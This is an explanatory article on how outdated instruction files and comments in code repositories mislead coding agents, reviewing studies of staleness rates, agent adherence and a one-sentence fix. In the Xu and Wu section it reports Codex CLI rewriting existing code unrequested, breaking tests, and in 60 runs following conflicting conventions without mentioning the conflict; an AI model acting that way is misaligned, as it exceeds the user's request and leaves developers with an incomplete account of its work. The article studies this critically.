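# How outdated repository content misleads coding agents

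## What a coding agent reads in a repository and how it goes out of date

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it has finished a task. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Strictly speaking, each is a harness, the software that gives the model its input and carries out its commands. The model's context is everything available to it when it writes, from the user's request to the output of the last command.

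A new session starts with almost nothing in that context about the project. The agent has to learn the build commands, the folder layout and the team's habits from the repository, which holds the project's code, documentation and history. People wrote most of that text to describe the project as it was at the time. The code then changed, and often nobody updated the text.

### One session, step by step

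When a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests, the harness first builds a prompt around the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of the Codex prompt in order: general instructions and a list of tools, a message about file permissions, the user's and project's standing instructions, a note of the current directory, and finally the request.

The standing instructions come from instruction files, plain text files that the harness loads at the start of every session. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads at most one AGENTS.md file per directory from the project's root down to the current folder, joins them in that order and stops at 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and, by default, uses AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also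 loads instruction files in subfolders later, once the agent opens something there.

The model then either writes a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs each requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In the failing-tests example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

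Outdated text can mislead the agent at almost any of these steps. If the test command is wrong, the agent may check nothing at the start or end of the job, and if a path is wrong, it searches in the wrong place.

### How project facts reach the model

Coding agents load instruction files into context automatically, even when the files are irrelevant to the task. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories. Of the files whose content was classified, 69.9% contained implementation details, 67.7% described the architecture and 62.3% gave build and run commands. A refactor or a change of tooling can make any of these wrong. The study also found that developers maintain the files mostly through small additions and seldom delete content.

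Most other project text reaches the model through tool calls. When the agent opens a source file, a README, a design note or a test log, the harness pastes in the contents, including any old comments. Models learn to give this tool output lower priority than instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) use this difference to explain what happens when an instruction file and the code disagree.

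Some products put a retrieval index between the agent and the repository. The index is a searchable store of code fragments that the software prepares ahead of time, so the agent can look up code by meaning as well as by exact words. Because the index is a copy, it can lag behind the repository. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* describes an index that processes changed files after someone merges code into the default branch. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, said in its help pages that its index synced roughly every five minutes. Cursor has since dropped the index and now searches the files on the user's machine directly, according to a reply in the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*. That removes the lag, but a direct search will turn up an outdated comment as readily as an accurate one.

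The remaining route is parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training rather than from the repository or anything else in its context. It covers popular libraries and common tools, in the versions that were current or well represented when the training data was assembled.

These sources sometimes disagree, which is usually called a knowledge conflict. The context may conflict with the model's parametric knowledge, as when a project uses a newer version of a library than the one the model saw most often in training. Two parts of the context may also conflict with each other, as when an instruction file prescribes one way of logging and every module uses another. In either case, the agent has to write something, and it may do so without mentioning the conflict.

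A dependable date on each fact would help, but none of these routes supplies one. An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown with no required fields, so it need not include dates. Codex rereads it on every run and so gets the latest wording, but that wording may no longer be true. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, Claude Code does not reread CLAUDE.md at each turn, so an edit made during a session may not take effect until the next one. Claude Code also strips block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so a note such as "last checked in March" in one of those comments would never reach the model.

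Version control records when each line last changed, and an agent can look that up with a command, but the date is weak evidence of whether the line is still correct. A four-year-old line about a database may be correct, while this morning's refactor may have made a line from last week wrong. The closest thing to an exception is auto memory, Anthropic's name for the notes that Claude Code's agent saves for its own later sessions. When such a note begins with a metadata header, the harness stamps it with the time of writing. A later session can then see when the note was written, but still has to work out separately whether it is correct.

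### What counts as stale

Stale content is text or code that was once correct for the project and that a later change made wrong, while the repository still presents it as current. It is benign when its author wrote it in good faith, with no intent to mislead. Some typical cases:

- A moved folder: an instruction file places the API handlers in `src/api/handlers/`, and the team has since moved them.
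- An abandoned convention: the line "Use print() for progress messages" stays in CLAUDE.md after the team has switched to logging (Xu and Wu's example).
- A replaced library function: a helper module still calls a function that the library's maintainers have removed in favour of another.
- A superseded design note: a decision record names one database, and a later record chose a different one.

This happens in busy, well-run projects too. Xu and Wu report that after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard from version 18 of the interface library React to version 19, a file of agent instructions still listed the old version for another 13 days. In OpenAI's repository for Codex CLI, an instruction to update a document stayed in an AGENTS.md file for 24 days after somebody deleted the document.

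Outdated content is a different problem from missing, irrelevant or malicious content. Content is missing if, for example, nobody ever wrote down that the tests need a local database. It is irrelevant if it is accurate but doesn't help with the task, such as a description of the release process when the agent is fixing a typo. It is malicious if an attacker planted it, and then the defence is to distrust the source. Distrust works poorly against outdated content, because the source is usually a colleague and most of what the colleague wrote may still be right.

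When CLAUDE.md prescribes one thing and the code does another, it is hard to tell from within a session whether the rule is stale. The rule may instead be aspirational, in which case the team does not follow it and it was never true of the code. Anthropic advises against filling CLAUDE.md with such rules. The team may also be halfway through a migration, in which case the file is ahead of the code and the agent should follow the file.

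According to Anthropic's help page, outdated instructions are worse than none. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, thinks the same of a warning about a generated directory that has since moved. Both give this advice from experience and offer no measurements.

### How far agents obey instruction files

If agents ignored these files, a stale line in one would be harmless. They don't ignore them, though obedience is patchy.

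*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that an instruction file changes an agent's behaviour. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects. The target rule, which was deliberately pointless, was to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without an instruction file, so the file was the reason it appeared in other sessions.

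McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance. For length and contradiction, the statistics favour "no effect"; for position and number of files, the experiment only failed to find one. The length result conflicts with Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. However, the rule tested was to add a fixed comment, which is about as easy as a rule gets, and results may differ for harder rules. The findings give no reason to expect that agents will follow an outdated rule less often because it is deep in a long file.

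Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, linked 621 snapshots of instruction files from real projects to 6,541 commits by agents. They had a model write small scripts to check whether each commit complied, and could test 2,053 instructions this way. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every commit where they applied, 37.3% in none, and the rest in some. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

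I would not rely on the exact figures. Half the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, and about a quarter had exactly one, so those could only score 0% or 100%. When the researchers inspected 94 of the accepted, automatically written scripts by hand, only 71.3% correctly implemented the rule they were meant to test. The study also didn't test agents without the file, so they may have followed some of the rules anyway. The scoring would also count an agent as disobedient if it sensibly ignored an outdated rule.

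### Whether the files help

An agent that follows an instruction file does not necessarily do better work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files improve agents' work, using four combinations of harness and model on two sets of Python tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of 300 real GitHub issues from 11 popular repositories, none of which has an instruction file written by its developers. The second was CTXBENCH, a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had committed such a file.

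Each agent worked without an instruction file and with one that it had generated itself, using the command its maker recommends. On CTXBENCH it also worked with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if all tests passed afterwards. These are the CTXBENCH results, with the average cost per task in brackets:

| Harness and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
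| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |

Each success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so most of the differences within a row mean little. Averaged over the agents, generated files lowered success by 2 points on CTXBENCH and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The evidence for higher cost is much stronger. Generated files raised cost by an average of 20% and 23% on the two benchmarks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. An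 earlier abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reported that the files tend to reduce success, and some later papers repeat that claim, but the current version no longer supports it.

The files changed what agents did, so inattention does not explain the missing benefit. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. They used tools specific to one repository 2.5 times per task when a file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for the added cost. But overviews of the codebase did not get them to the relevant files any sooner.

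Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat what an agent can read elsewhere. To test this, they deleted the other documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories (Markdown files, example code and the `docs/` folder) and reran three of the four agents, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Instruction files therefore seem to matter most in projects with little other documentation, where an agent also has only the code to check them against.

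Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured speed and reached a more favorable conclusion. They took 124 merged changes of at most 100 lines each from 10 repositories and had Codex redo each one from the same starting point, once with the AGENTS.md file and once without it. With the file, the median running time fell 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens (the units of text a model produces) fell 16.58%. They did not test whether the code was correct, beyond checking a sample of 50 tasks for empty or trivial changes.

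The two studies' efficiency results differ, and nobody has yet shown why. Task size may be a factor, since the CTXBENCH changes averaged 119 edited lines and reached as many as 1,973. The selection of files may be another, since Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a project description.

Neither study varied whether the files were current. Both compared having no file with having the developers' file as it stood just before the change in question, including any outdated lines. An average effect near zero could mean that the files do nothing, or that the help from correct lines offsets the harm from outdated ones. To tell which, an experiment would have to keep the repository and task fixed and change only whether a given line is still true.

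## How much of what repositories tell agents is out of date

A program can check part of an instruction file against the code, such as whether a function, file or folder still exists, or whether one part of the code imports another. It can't easily tell whether a team still prefers short commit messages. Two studies from 2026 measured the part that programs can check. Both started from data that Galster and colleagues had collected on GitHub, so their samples probably overlap.

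### Names that have disappeared from the code

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for names that an instruction file still mentions after they have gone from the code. They reused DOCER, a checker for READMEs and wikis that Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) introduced in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*. From 4,420 repositories with usable instruction files they drew 356 at random, which had 612 such files between them. For each file, the procedure has five steps:

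1. Download the repository with its history.
2. Run a list of text patterns over the current instruction file and pull out everything that looks like code, such as function names and file paths. This produced 29,454 candidates.
3. Search for each candidate in the code as it stood when somebody first committed the instruction file. The search skips READMEs and instruction files, so a mention there does not count as a match.
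4. Repeat the search in today's code.
5. Compare the two snapshots. A name found in both is valid, and a name found only in the old one is stale. A name found in neither was probably never code, and the procedure discards it.

In the workflow tool Dagu, for example, a CLAUDE.md file mentions the function `runDAGs`, which existed when the file was created but is now gone, apparently renamed during an interface rewrite. Other outdated references include one to a deleted conversion script and one to a library that a Microsoft project no longer uses.

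Of the 18,048 names that existed in the old snapshot, 230 (1.27%) had disappeared. They came from 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample, 95% confidence interval 18.8% to 27.2%). The rate per name was similar for CLAUDE.md (1.42%) and AGENTS.md (1.04%).

False alarms make these figures too high. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 names by hand and judged 32 (64%) to be stale, 12 false alarms and 6 ambiguous. DOCER's patterns also match ordinary English words, and the tool counts such a word as stale if it once appeared in the code and later disappeared. A name that does come from the code can also be a false alarm. When Tan and colleagues reported outdated references to 15 Google projects, four accepted the report, four rejected it and seven had not answered. In one of the rejected cases, a build flag was no longer in the source code, but the documentation was still useful to people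 with several versions of Python installed.

If 64% of the whole set is genuine, that leaves about 147 cases, or 0.8% of the names checked. The share of repositories affected falls by less, because a repository with several flagged names still counts if only one is genuine. If every flagged name had the same independent 64% chance of being genuine, between 15% and 19% of repositories would have at least one genuine case.

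The figures are also too low because the design misses some stale names. It considers only names that were already in the code when the instruction file was new. If a team created the file in January, added a function in March, documented it in the file and deleted it in June, the function is never counted. Since teams maintain these files mostly by adding to them, the design could miss many such names. It also counts a name as valid if it still exists, even when the text around it is wrong, such as when the file recommends a function for a job that another function now does. Nobody knows how many cases the method misses. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise prevalence.

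### Why 1.27% and 23% are compatible

The two rates describe the same 230 names. The sample had 18,048 checked names in 356 repositories, or about 51 per repository. If each name had an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, the chance that a repository had at least one stale name would be

1 − (1 − 0.0127)^51 ≈ 0.48.

So even a very low rate per name would affect nearly half of all repositories if stale names were spread at random. The observed share is only about half of that because stale names cluster. A single rename or rewrite can make several lines wrong, while most repositories have no stale names. The affected repositories had 2.8 stale names on average, with a median of one and a maximum of 20.

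Tan and colleagues' results for READMEs and wikis illustrate how much depends on the number of references a project has:

| Sample | References per project | Stale references | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files (Treude and Baltes) | 51 | 1.27% | 23.0% |
| READMEs and wikis, 1,000 most popular GitHub projects (Tan and colleagues) | 220 | 3.9% | 28.9% |
| READMEs and wikis, Google's projects (Tan and colleagues) | 26 | 2.7% | 5.4% |

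Outdated references were about 1.4 times as common in the popular projects as in Google's when measured per reference, and five times as common when measured per project. Tan and colleagues suspect that Google's projects are easier to keep current because they are smaller. Google's projects also have far fewer references that could go stale.

The top row is not strictly comparable with the others because the 2022 study took its old snapshot from the document's last update, not its first commit. Its check therefore includes names added after the first commit, but misses any name that had already disappeared by the last update.

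Agents see the instruction file in every session, so the share of repositories with at least one outdated name estimates how many projects regularly expose agents to one. The share of all names that are outdated is closer to the chance that a particular name is gone when an agent relies on it.

### Folder and file paths

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked a larger sample of 3,346 projects in ten programming languages, excluding tutorials, homework and personal configuration repositories. They looked for two kinds of statement about a project's architecture. A path claim names a folder or file, as in "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`". A dependency rule restricts which parts of the code may import which others.

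A script collected 41,090 path claims from the instruction files and looked for each path in the project as it stood in early 2026. It failed to find 5.3% of them, and 12.2% of the 1,857 path claims in the same projects' READMEs. Many of these missing paths were not errors, because the script also picked up placeholders, build outputs and paths in the user's own project, which are common in READMEs. After labelling 300 of the missing paths by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated the real error rate at 2.2% in instruction files (95% interval 1.9–2.6%) and 3.5% in READMEs (2.7–4.6%). They regard the two rates as similar, but the instruction files contain over twenty times as many paths that could be wrong.

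Only some of the 2.2% is stale. The researchers estimate that 56% of the real errors were wrong from the start: a layout that was planned but never built, a file name with the wrong capitals, or a file that seems to be invented. The other 44% were once correct. These stale claims make up about 1% of all path claims, close to the 0.8% that Treude and Baltes's data give for code names after the hand check. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two teams used such different methods.

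The study also followed claims through each project's history, commit by commit. Of 44,732 path claims that were correct when they entered an instruction file, 1,151 (2.6%) later went stale because the path disappeared. Teams had fixed 706 of these (61%) by the end of the study. They usually corrected a path while changing the code or left it wrong for a long time. Of the fixes, 61% were effectively in the same commit that moved or deleted the code, 75% came on the same day, and only 8% took more than 30 days. The 445 unfixed claims had been stale for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

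It is hard to tell from this study how long outdated claims remain uncorrected, because it covered a median of only 67 days per file. The 59 days are the age of claims that were still uncorrected, so their full lifetime must be longer. Older documentation suggests it can be much longer. In the popular projects Tan and colleagues examined, the outdated references had been that way for an average of 4.7 years.

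The short window also weakens a conclusion about timing. Among claims that went stale, the median time from writing to staleness was 20 days, and Ghimire and Damian infer that claims go stale early rather than decaying slowly. But they followed the typical claim for only 1.7 months, too short a time to see it go stale in its sixth month, so the median was likely to be short whatever the true pattern. Their rate of about one stale claim per 100 claims per month is more useful, as long as nobody extrapolates it over several years.

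Teams fixed 73% of stale paths in AGENTS.md, 59% in CLAUDE.md and 43% in GitHub Copilot instruction files. Paths under a heading about structure or architecture went stale about half as often as paths elsewhere.

### Rules that the code has never followed

Dependency rules matched the code much less often than paths did. Ghimire and Damian found the rules by filtering the files for sentences with words such as "never" and "import". A language model translated each rule into a form that a program could test, and a person reviewed every translation. About half of the sentences that stated a rule were too vague to test. The rest yielded 184 rules from 115 projects, which an ordinary program compared with the import statements in the code.

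For 33 of the 184 rules (18%), the code already contained forbidden imports on the day somebody wrote the rule. A reviewer confirmed these 33 cases and rejected 18 others that the program had flagged. The true number is probably higher, because a person rechecked 40 of the rules that the program had passed and found violations of 5. The program found only four rules that had gone stale, meaning that the code followed them at first and violated them later.

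The violations were mostly older than the rules. In 26 of the 33 cases, every forbidden import was in the code before the project had any instruction file at all. Some examples, with the number of forbidden imports when the rule was new and at the end of the study:

| Rule (shortened) | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI, a library of interface components; we are removing it | 132 | 74 |
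| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| No dependencies on the legacy package `pkg/og/`, which is being phased out | 21 | 21 |

Such a rule may be an aim, stating how the team wants new code to look. It isn't stale, because it was never true of the code. A description of the project becomes wrong when the project changes, but existing code that goes against an aim doesn't make the aim wrong. The MUI rule is plainly an aim, since its text mentions the removal and the number of forbidden imports fell by almost half during the study. Several of the other broken rules about external libraries also describe a move away from a library.

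Descriptions and aims call for opposite responses when they disagree with the code. If a description disagrees, the code is usually right and the file needs correcting. If the code doesn't yet meet an aim, an agent that copies the surrounding code adds to the work of the migration. Instruction files mix both in one list, usually without marking which is which. A new colleague who read the `encoding/json` rule and then found 107 imports of that package would probably ask somebody about it.

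A broken rule may not be a goal that the team is still pursuing. The count for `encoding/json` did not change, which could mean that the migration has not begun, that the team has quietly given it up, or that the rule's author never checked the code. A window of about two months is too short to tell which. Across the whole set of rules, new violations were rare. Of the 7,480 commits that changed covered code after the rules were in place, only 14 added a confirmed violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits with a visible trace of an agent and 0.16% for other commits, a difference that is not statistically significant. But most of these rules had never been broken, so the low rate is weak evidence about the ones that had.

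### How teams maintain the files

A file that nobody revisits cannot keep up with the code, and a sizeable minority of instruction files have had no edits since their creation. Estimates of the share vary:

- 18%, counting a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set, in a census of 22,854 popular and active repositories by Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*
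- 24 of 100 files from highly starred projects, according to dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*
- 33% to 41%, depending on the agent, in the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied
- 38% of the files in Ghimire and Damian's sample
- half of the AGENTS.md files in an earlier study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, as Zarzycki reports it.

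Part of the spread comes from the choice of projects. Timing may matter too, because Zarzycki collected the files in October 2026, which gave many teams longer to revise them. Files in the older `.cursorrules` format for the Cursor editor seem to have been maintained less well. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that most of those files never changed after they were introduced.

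An unedited file may still be accurate if its project hasn't changed. But the projects behind the 24 files in dos Santos and colleagues' sample all had further commits after the file appeared, and two had more than 1,500.

Regular edits to instruction files don't guarantee that old lines are removed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues hand-labelled 100 later commits to these files. Developers added instructions in 66 of the commits and reworded existing ones in 32, while deletion accounted for 19 of the 139 labels. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and median deletions were below 15 words for every type of file.

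*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories, from the commit that added each one to the commit, if any, that removed it. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life. Of the instructions that were removed, 67.2% disappeared in wholesale rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three quarters of the file. After these rewrites, files grew again, faster than before.

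Outside these rewrites, an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it aged. The opposite would be expected if people mainly deleted instructions because they were out of date. Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why an instruction is there and are afraid to remove it. A statistical model based on the alternative idea, that bad instructions are deleted early and good ones survive, fitted the data worse. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives give no reason, which is consistent with Chakrabarti's explanation. Whatever the cause, developers are least likely to individually delete the oldest instructions, which have had the most time to become wrong.

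Agents now do some of the documentation upkeep themselves. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 33,097 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by coding agents and found that 41.5% changed some documentation. AGENTS.md was among the files agents changed most often, in 692 pull requests. Of the 4,386 pull requests that changed both code and documentation over several commits, 42.6% first changed both in the same commit. Where the order was visible, agents changed code first in 82.5% of cases.

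That lag does little harm if the team updates the documentation before merging the pull request, although anyone who starts from the unfinished branch will read old text beside new code. Changes that never reach the documentation are a bigger concern. Of the pull requests that changed code, 63% did not update the documentation. Many of them will have had nothing to update, and Gao and Chen's counts don't distinguish those from the ones that left a file out of date.

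## Convention files that contradict the existing code

Many lines in an instruction file state conventions, such as whether modules report progress with `print` or with a logging library. Programs can seldom check such lines against the code, but an agent could, because it normally reads some of the existing code before adding to it. In two studies from 2026 that tested what agents do when a written convention and the code disagree, agents nearly always followed the written convention. A stale convention would do little harm if agents gave the existing code more weight than the file.

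### Forty projects whose files contradict their code

For an experiment published in October 2026, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each has three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The request describes only what the feature should do. Implementing the feature requires four or five choices of convention, and for each choice the instruction file contradicts the convention used consistently in the existing code.

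The choices fall into 16 kinds, including how the program outputs messages, stores amounts of money and handles configuration. Each kind appears in 11 or 12 projects, split about evenly between the two directions. For example, some files prescribe `print` where the code uses logging, and others prescribe the reverse. Without that balance, an agent that simply prefers logging would have appeared to follow the file whenever it prescribed logging.

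Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI used GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project's own file alone and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in all. The runs were unattended, so an agent could not ask which convention the team wanted.

A script checked whether each choice in the new code matched the file, the existing code or neither. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, was not told which runs had the extra sentence. It read the final replies and recorded whether each one named a conflict. The researchers restored the project's original tests, in case the agent had changed them, and ran them with hidden tests of the new feature.

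| | Claude Code, file alone | Claude Code, extra sentence | Codex CLI, file alone | Codex CLI, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

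Without the extra sentence, 649 of the 720 choices (90.1%) followed the instruction file. Only 30 (4.2%) matched the code, and 41 matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices, and Codex CLI in 93.9%.

For 14 of the 16 kinds of choice, both agents mostly did what the file prescribed. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Xu and Wu don't explain why, but it may be because new code has to exchange amounts and settings with the old modules, so a mismatch there is likely to cause an error, whereas a stray `print` is harmless.

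Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of the choices in those 79 runs followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules that "still use logging, pathlib, str.format() and absolute imports", contrary to the rules in CLAUDE.md. The word "still" implies that the code is out of date, so a developer who trusted the reply might well change the four modules and leave the stale file alone.

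Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only two replies. In 60 runs it followed the convention file without mentioning the conflict, so the developer could discover it only by reading the new code closely. In the other 20 it rewrote the existing code.

### A rewrite nobody requested

One of those 20 runs was on a project called kanbanlite. Its `model.py` defined `Column` as an enumeration, a fixed set of named values that other files can import. AGENTS.md prescribed plain string constants instead. The run went like this:

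1. Codex CLI put AGENTS.md into the model's context as a user message. The prompt then gave the feature request, which did not mention conventions.
2. To comply with AGENTS.md, the agent deleted the enumeration from `model.py` and defined string constants in its place.
3. The researchers restored the original tests, which import `Column`. The import failed because the name no longer existed.

Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from Python files that existed at the start. The 20 rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from a median of nine files. No project had more than eight working modules, so at least half of these runs must have changed other Python files too, probably tests.

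The original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites, though the rewritten programs may still have worked on their own. An agent that replaces an enumeration everywhere, including in the tests, can produce a consistent project that passes its new tests. But a colleague's unfinished branch or another program that imports `Column` would stop working, and the user had only asked for a feature.

The rewrites came from 12 of the 40 projects. Since Codex CLI did each project twice in this condition, it must have rewritten eight of them both times and four once. Something about those projects, or the conventions in their files, seems to make a rewrite more likely.

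All 17 test failures in the study came from rewrites. The runs that used the stale convention only in new code passed every test, probably because a function that prints its messages can return the same result as one that logs them. A team that relies on its tests would therefore notice most of the rewrites but miss the much more common cases in which an agent adds code in the old style.

The 90.1% should not be read as an error rate, because the agents were given no sign that the file was old. A file that differs from the code on four or five conventions at once could just as well be a new standard that the team hasn't applied yet, and a new colleague might also have followed it. The silence in 60 of the Codex runs and the unrequested rewrites are harder to excuse, since both would be poor behaviour whether the file or the code was out of date.

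### One sentence that gives the code precedence

When a repository's documentation and code disagree, the extra sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. Xu and Wu put it in the user-level instruction file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` or `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads for every project on that user's machine.

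Adding the sentence takes the user a minute, and it raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, a gain of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). Few interventions in this area have an effect this large. Codex CLI also stopped rewriting existing code, every run passed its tests, and the agents used slightly fewer tool calls and less time.

The sentence contains two instructions, one about precedence and one about reporting, and the experiment did not test them separately. For Claude Code, the precedence instruction must have caused the change in the code, since the agent was already reporting nearly every conflict without being told to. Codex CLI had reported almost none, so being told to look for inconsistencies may have contributed.

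If each developer's machine has an instruction to report conflicts between the convention file and the code, agents can find stale lines that nobody has noticed. Xu and Wu cite a finding by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that in 441 company repositories, developers committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never modified them. Teams that never open the file are unlikely to correct it, but the conflicts that agents report give them a list of lines to fix.

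The main limit is that Xu and Wu tested the sentence only where the file was outdated. It would mislead an agent in a project where the file is right and old code has not been updated to match. In the project that was removing the component library MUI, for instance, the sentence would give an agent good reason to add another MUI import. The agent should at least report the inconsistency, so a developer who reads the final reply could catch the mistake.

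Putting the sentence in a user-level file makes this limit more serious. The file applies to every project, including those halfway through a migration, and by then the user may have forgotten the sentence is there. The sentence may not give a clear answer in a half-migrated project, because the existing code uses both conventions. None of the 40 test projects had this problem, since each used one convention throughout.

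Xu and Wu also recommend that makers of agent software state in the system prompt that existing code takes precedence. Their results don't support that as a general default. In the three cases they traced, at Supabase and in OpenAI's Codex repository, the maintainers eventually changed the file to match the code. Three selected cases cannot show how often that is the right fix, and for most of the broken dependency rules in Ghimire and Damian's sample, the better fix appears to be changing the code. For now, the instruction suits projects whose owners know the code is current. Elsewhere, a safer version would still tell the agent to report conflicts but would not give code precedence over rules that describe a migration, though Xu and Wu did not test such a version.

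### A wrong standard compared with no standard

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found the same obedience two months earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They mostly studied what happens when an agent lacks a fact it needs for an edit, but they also considered what happens when it has two versions of that fact.

The agent's workspace contained a coding standard, `STYLE.md`, with ten rules covering matters such as money, timestamps, log messages and function names. The existing modules had examples of code covered by each rule, and these contradicted four of the rules in some trials and all ten in others. A script in the workspace issued programming tasks one at a time, each with different arithmetic, so the agent could not write one template and reuse it.

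In all 39 trials (100%; 95% interval, 91% to 100%), the agents followed the written standard on every contested decision. The trials covered three models in one harness and a second harness with a different design. Unlike Codex CLI in Xu and Wu's experiment, no agent edited the existing code to remove the contradiction.

In the first version of the experiment, the standard prescribed good practice and the code did something worse, so an agent that wrote sensible code would have seemed to follow the standard. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore ran the reverse, in which the standard prescribed the worse practice and the code used the better one. The agents still followed the standard. They calculated money in floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the surrounding modules used whole cents.

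A further experiment measured what a wrong standard costs. It used the same ten matters, with code that showed the better form, and compared three conditions with ten trials of twelve tasks each. Mohammadi and colleagues scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent used the better form:

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| A correct standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
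| No standard, only the code | 1,065 | 33% |
| A wrong standard that contradicted the code | 1,195 | 0% |

In the top and bottom rows, every trial with the correct standard produced the better form, and no trial with the wrong standard did.

The score in the middle row is surprisingly low. Even with no written rule to contradict the existing code, agents followed the code's conventions in only a third of decisions. They may not have opened the relevant modules, or they may have opened them and still written in their own usual style; the score doesn't show which. Either way, a team that deletes its conventions file and relies on agents to learn the conventions from the code may find that they often don't.

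Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. Their results support this for the file they tested, with 33% when it was deleted and 0% when it was left in place. But that file was wrong on all ten points, whereas a file that has simply gone out of date is usually wrong on some points and right on others.

The results allow a rough estimate for such mixed files. Suppose that agents follow every rule in the file, right or wrong, and choose the better form 33% of the time where the file has no rule. The first part of that assumption has some support, because in the trials with four contradictions the agents followed both the contested rules and the other six. The expected share of decisions in the better form would then be:

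| Wrong rules out of ten | Keep the file | Delete the whole file | Delete only the wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 93% |
| 4 | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| 7 | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

Under these assumptions, the whole file is worth deleting only if more than about two thirds of its rules are wrong. Deleting a file with one wrong rule in ten would do far more harm than good. The estimate treats all rules as equally important, but they aren't. The harm from one wrong rule about money can outweigh the benefit of nine correct ones about naming, so a team that finds such a rule should remove it the same day, regardless of the rest of the file.

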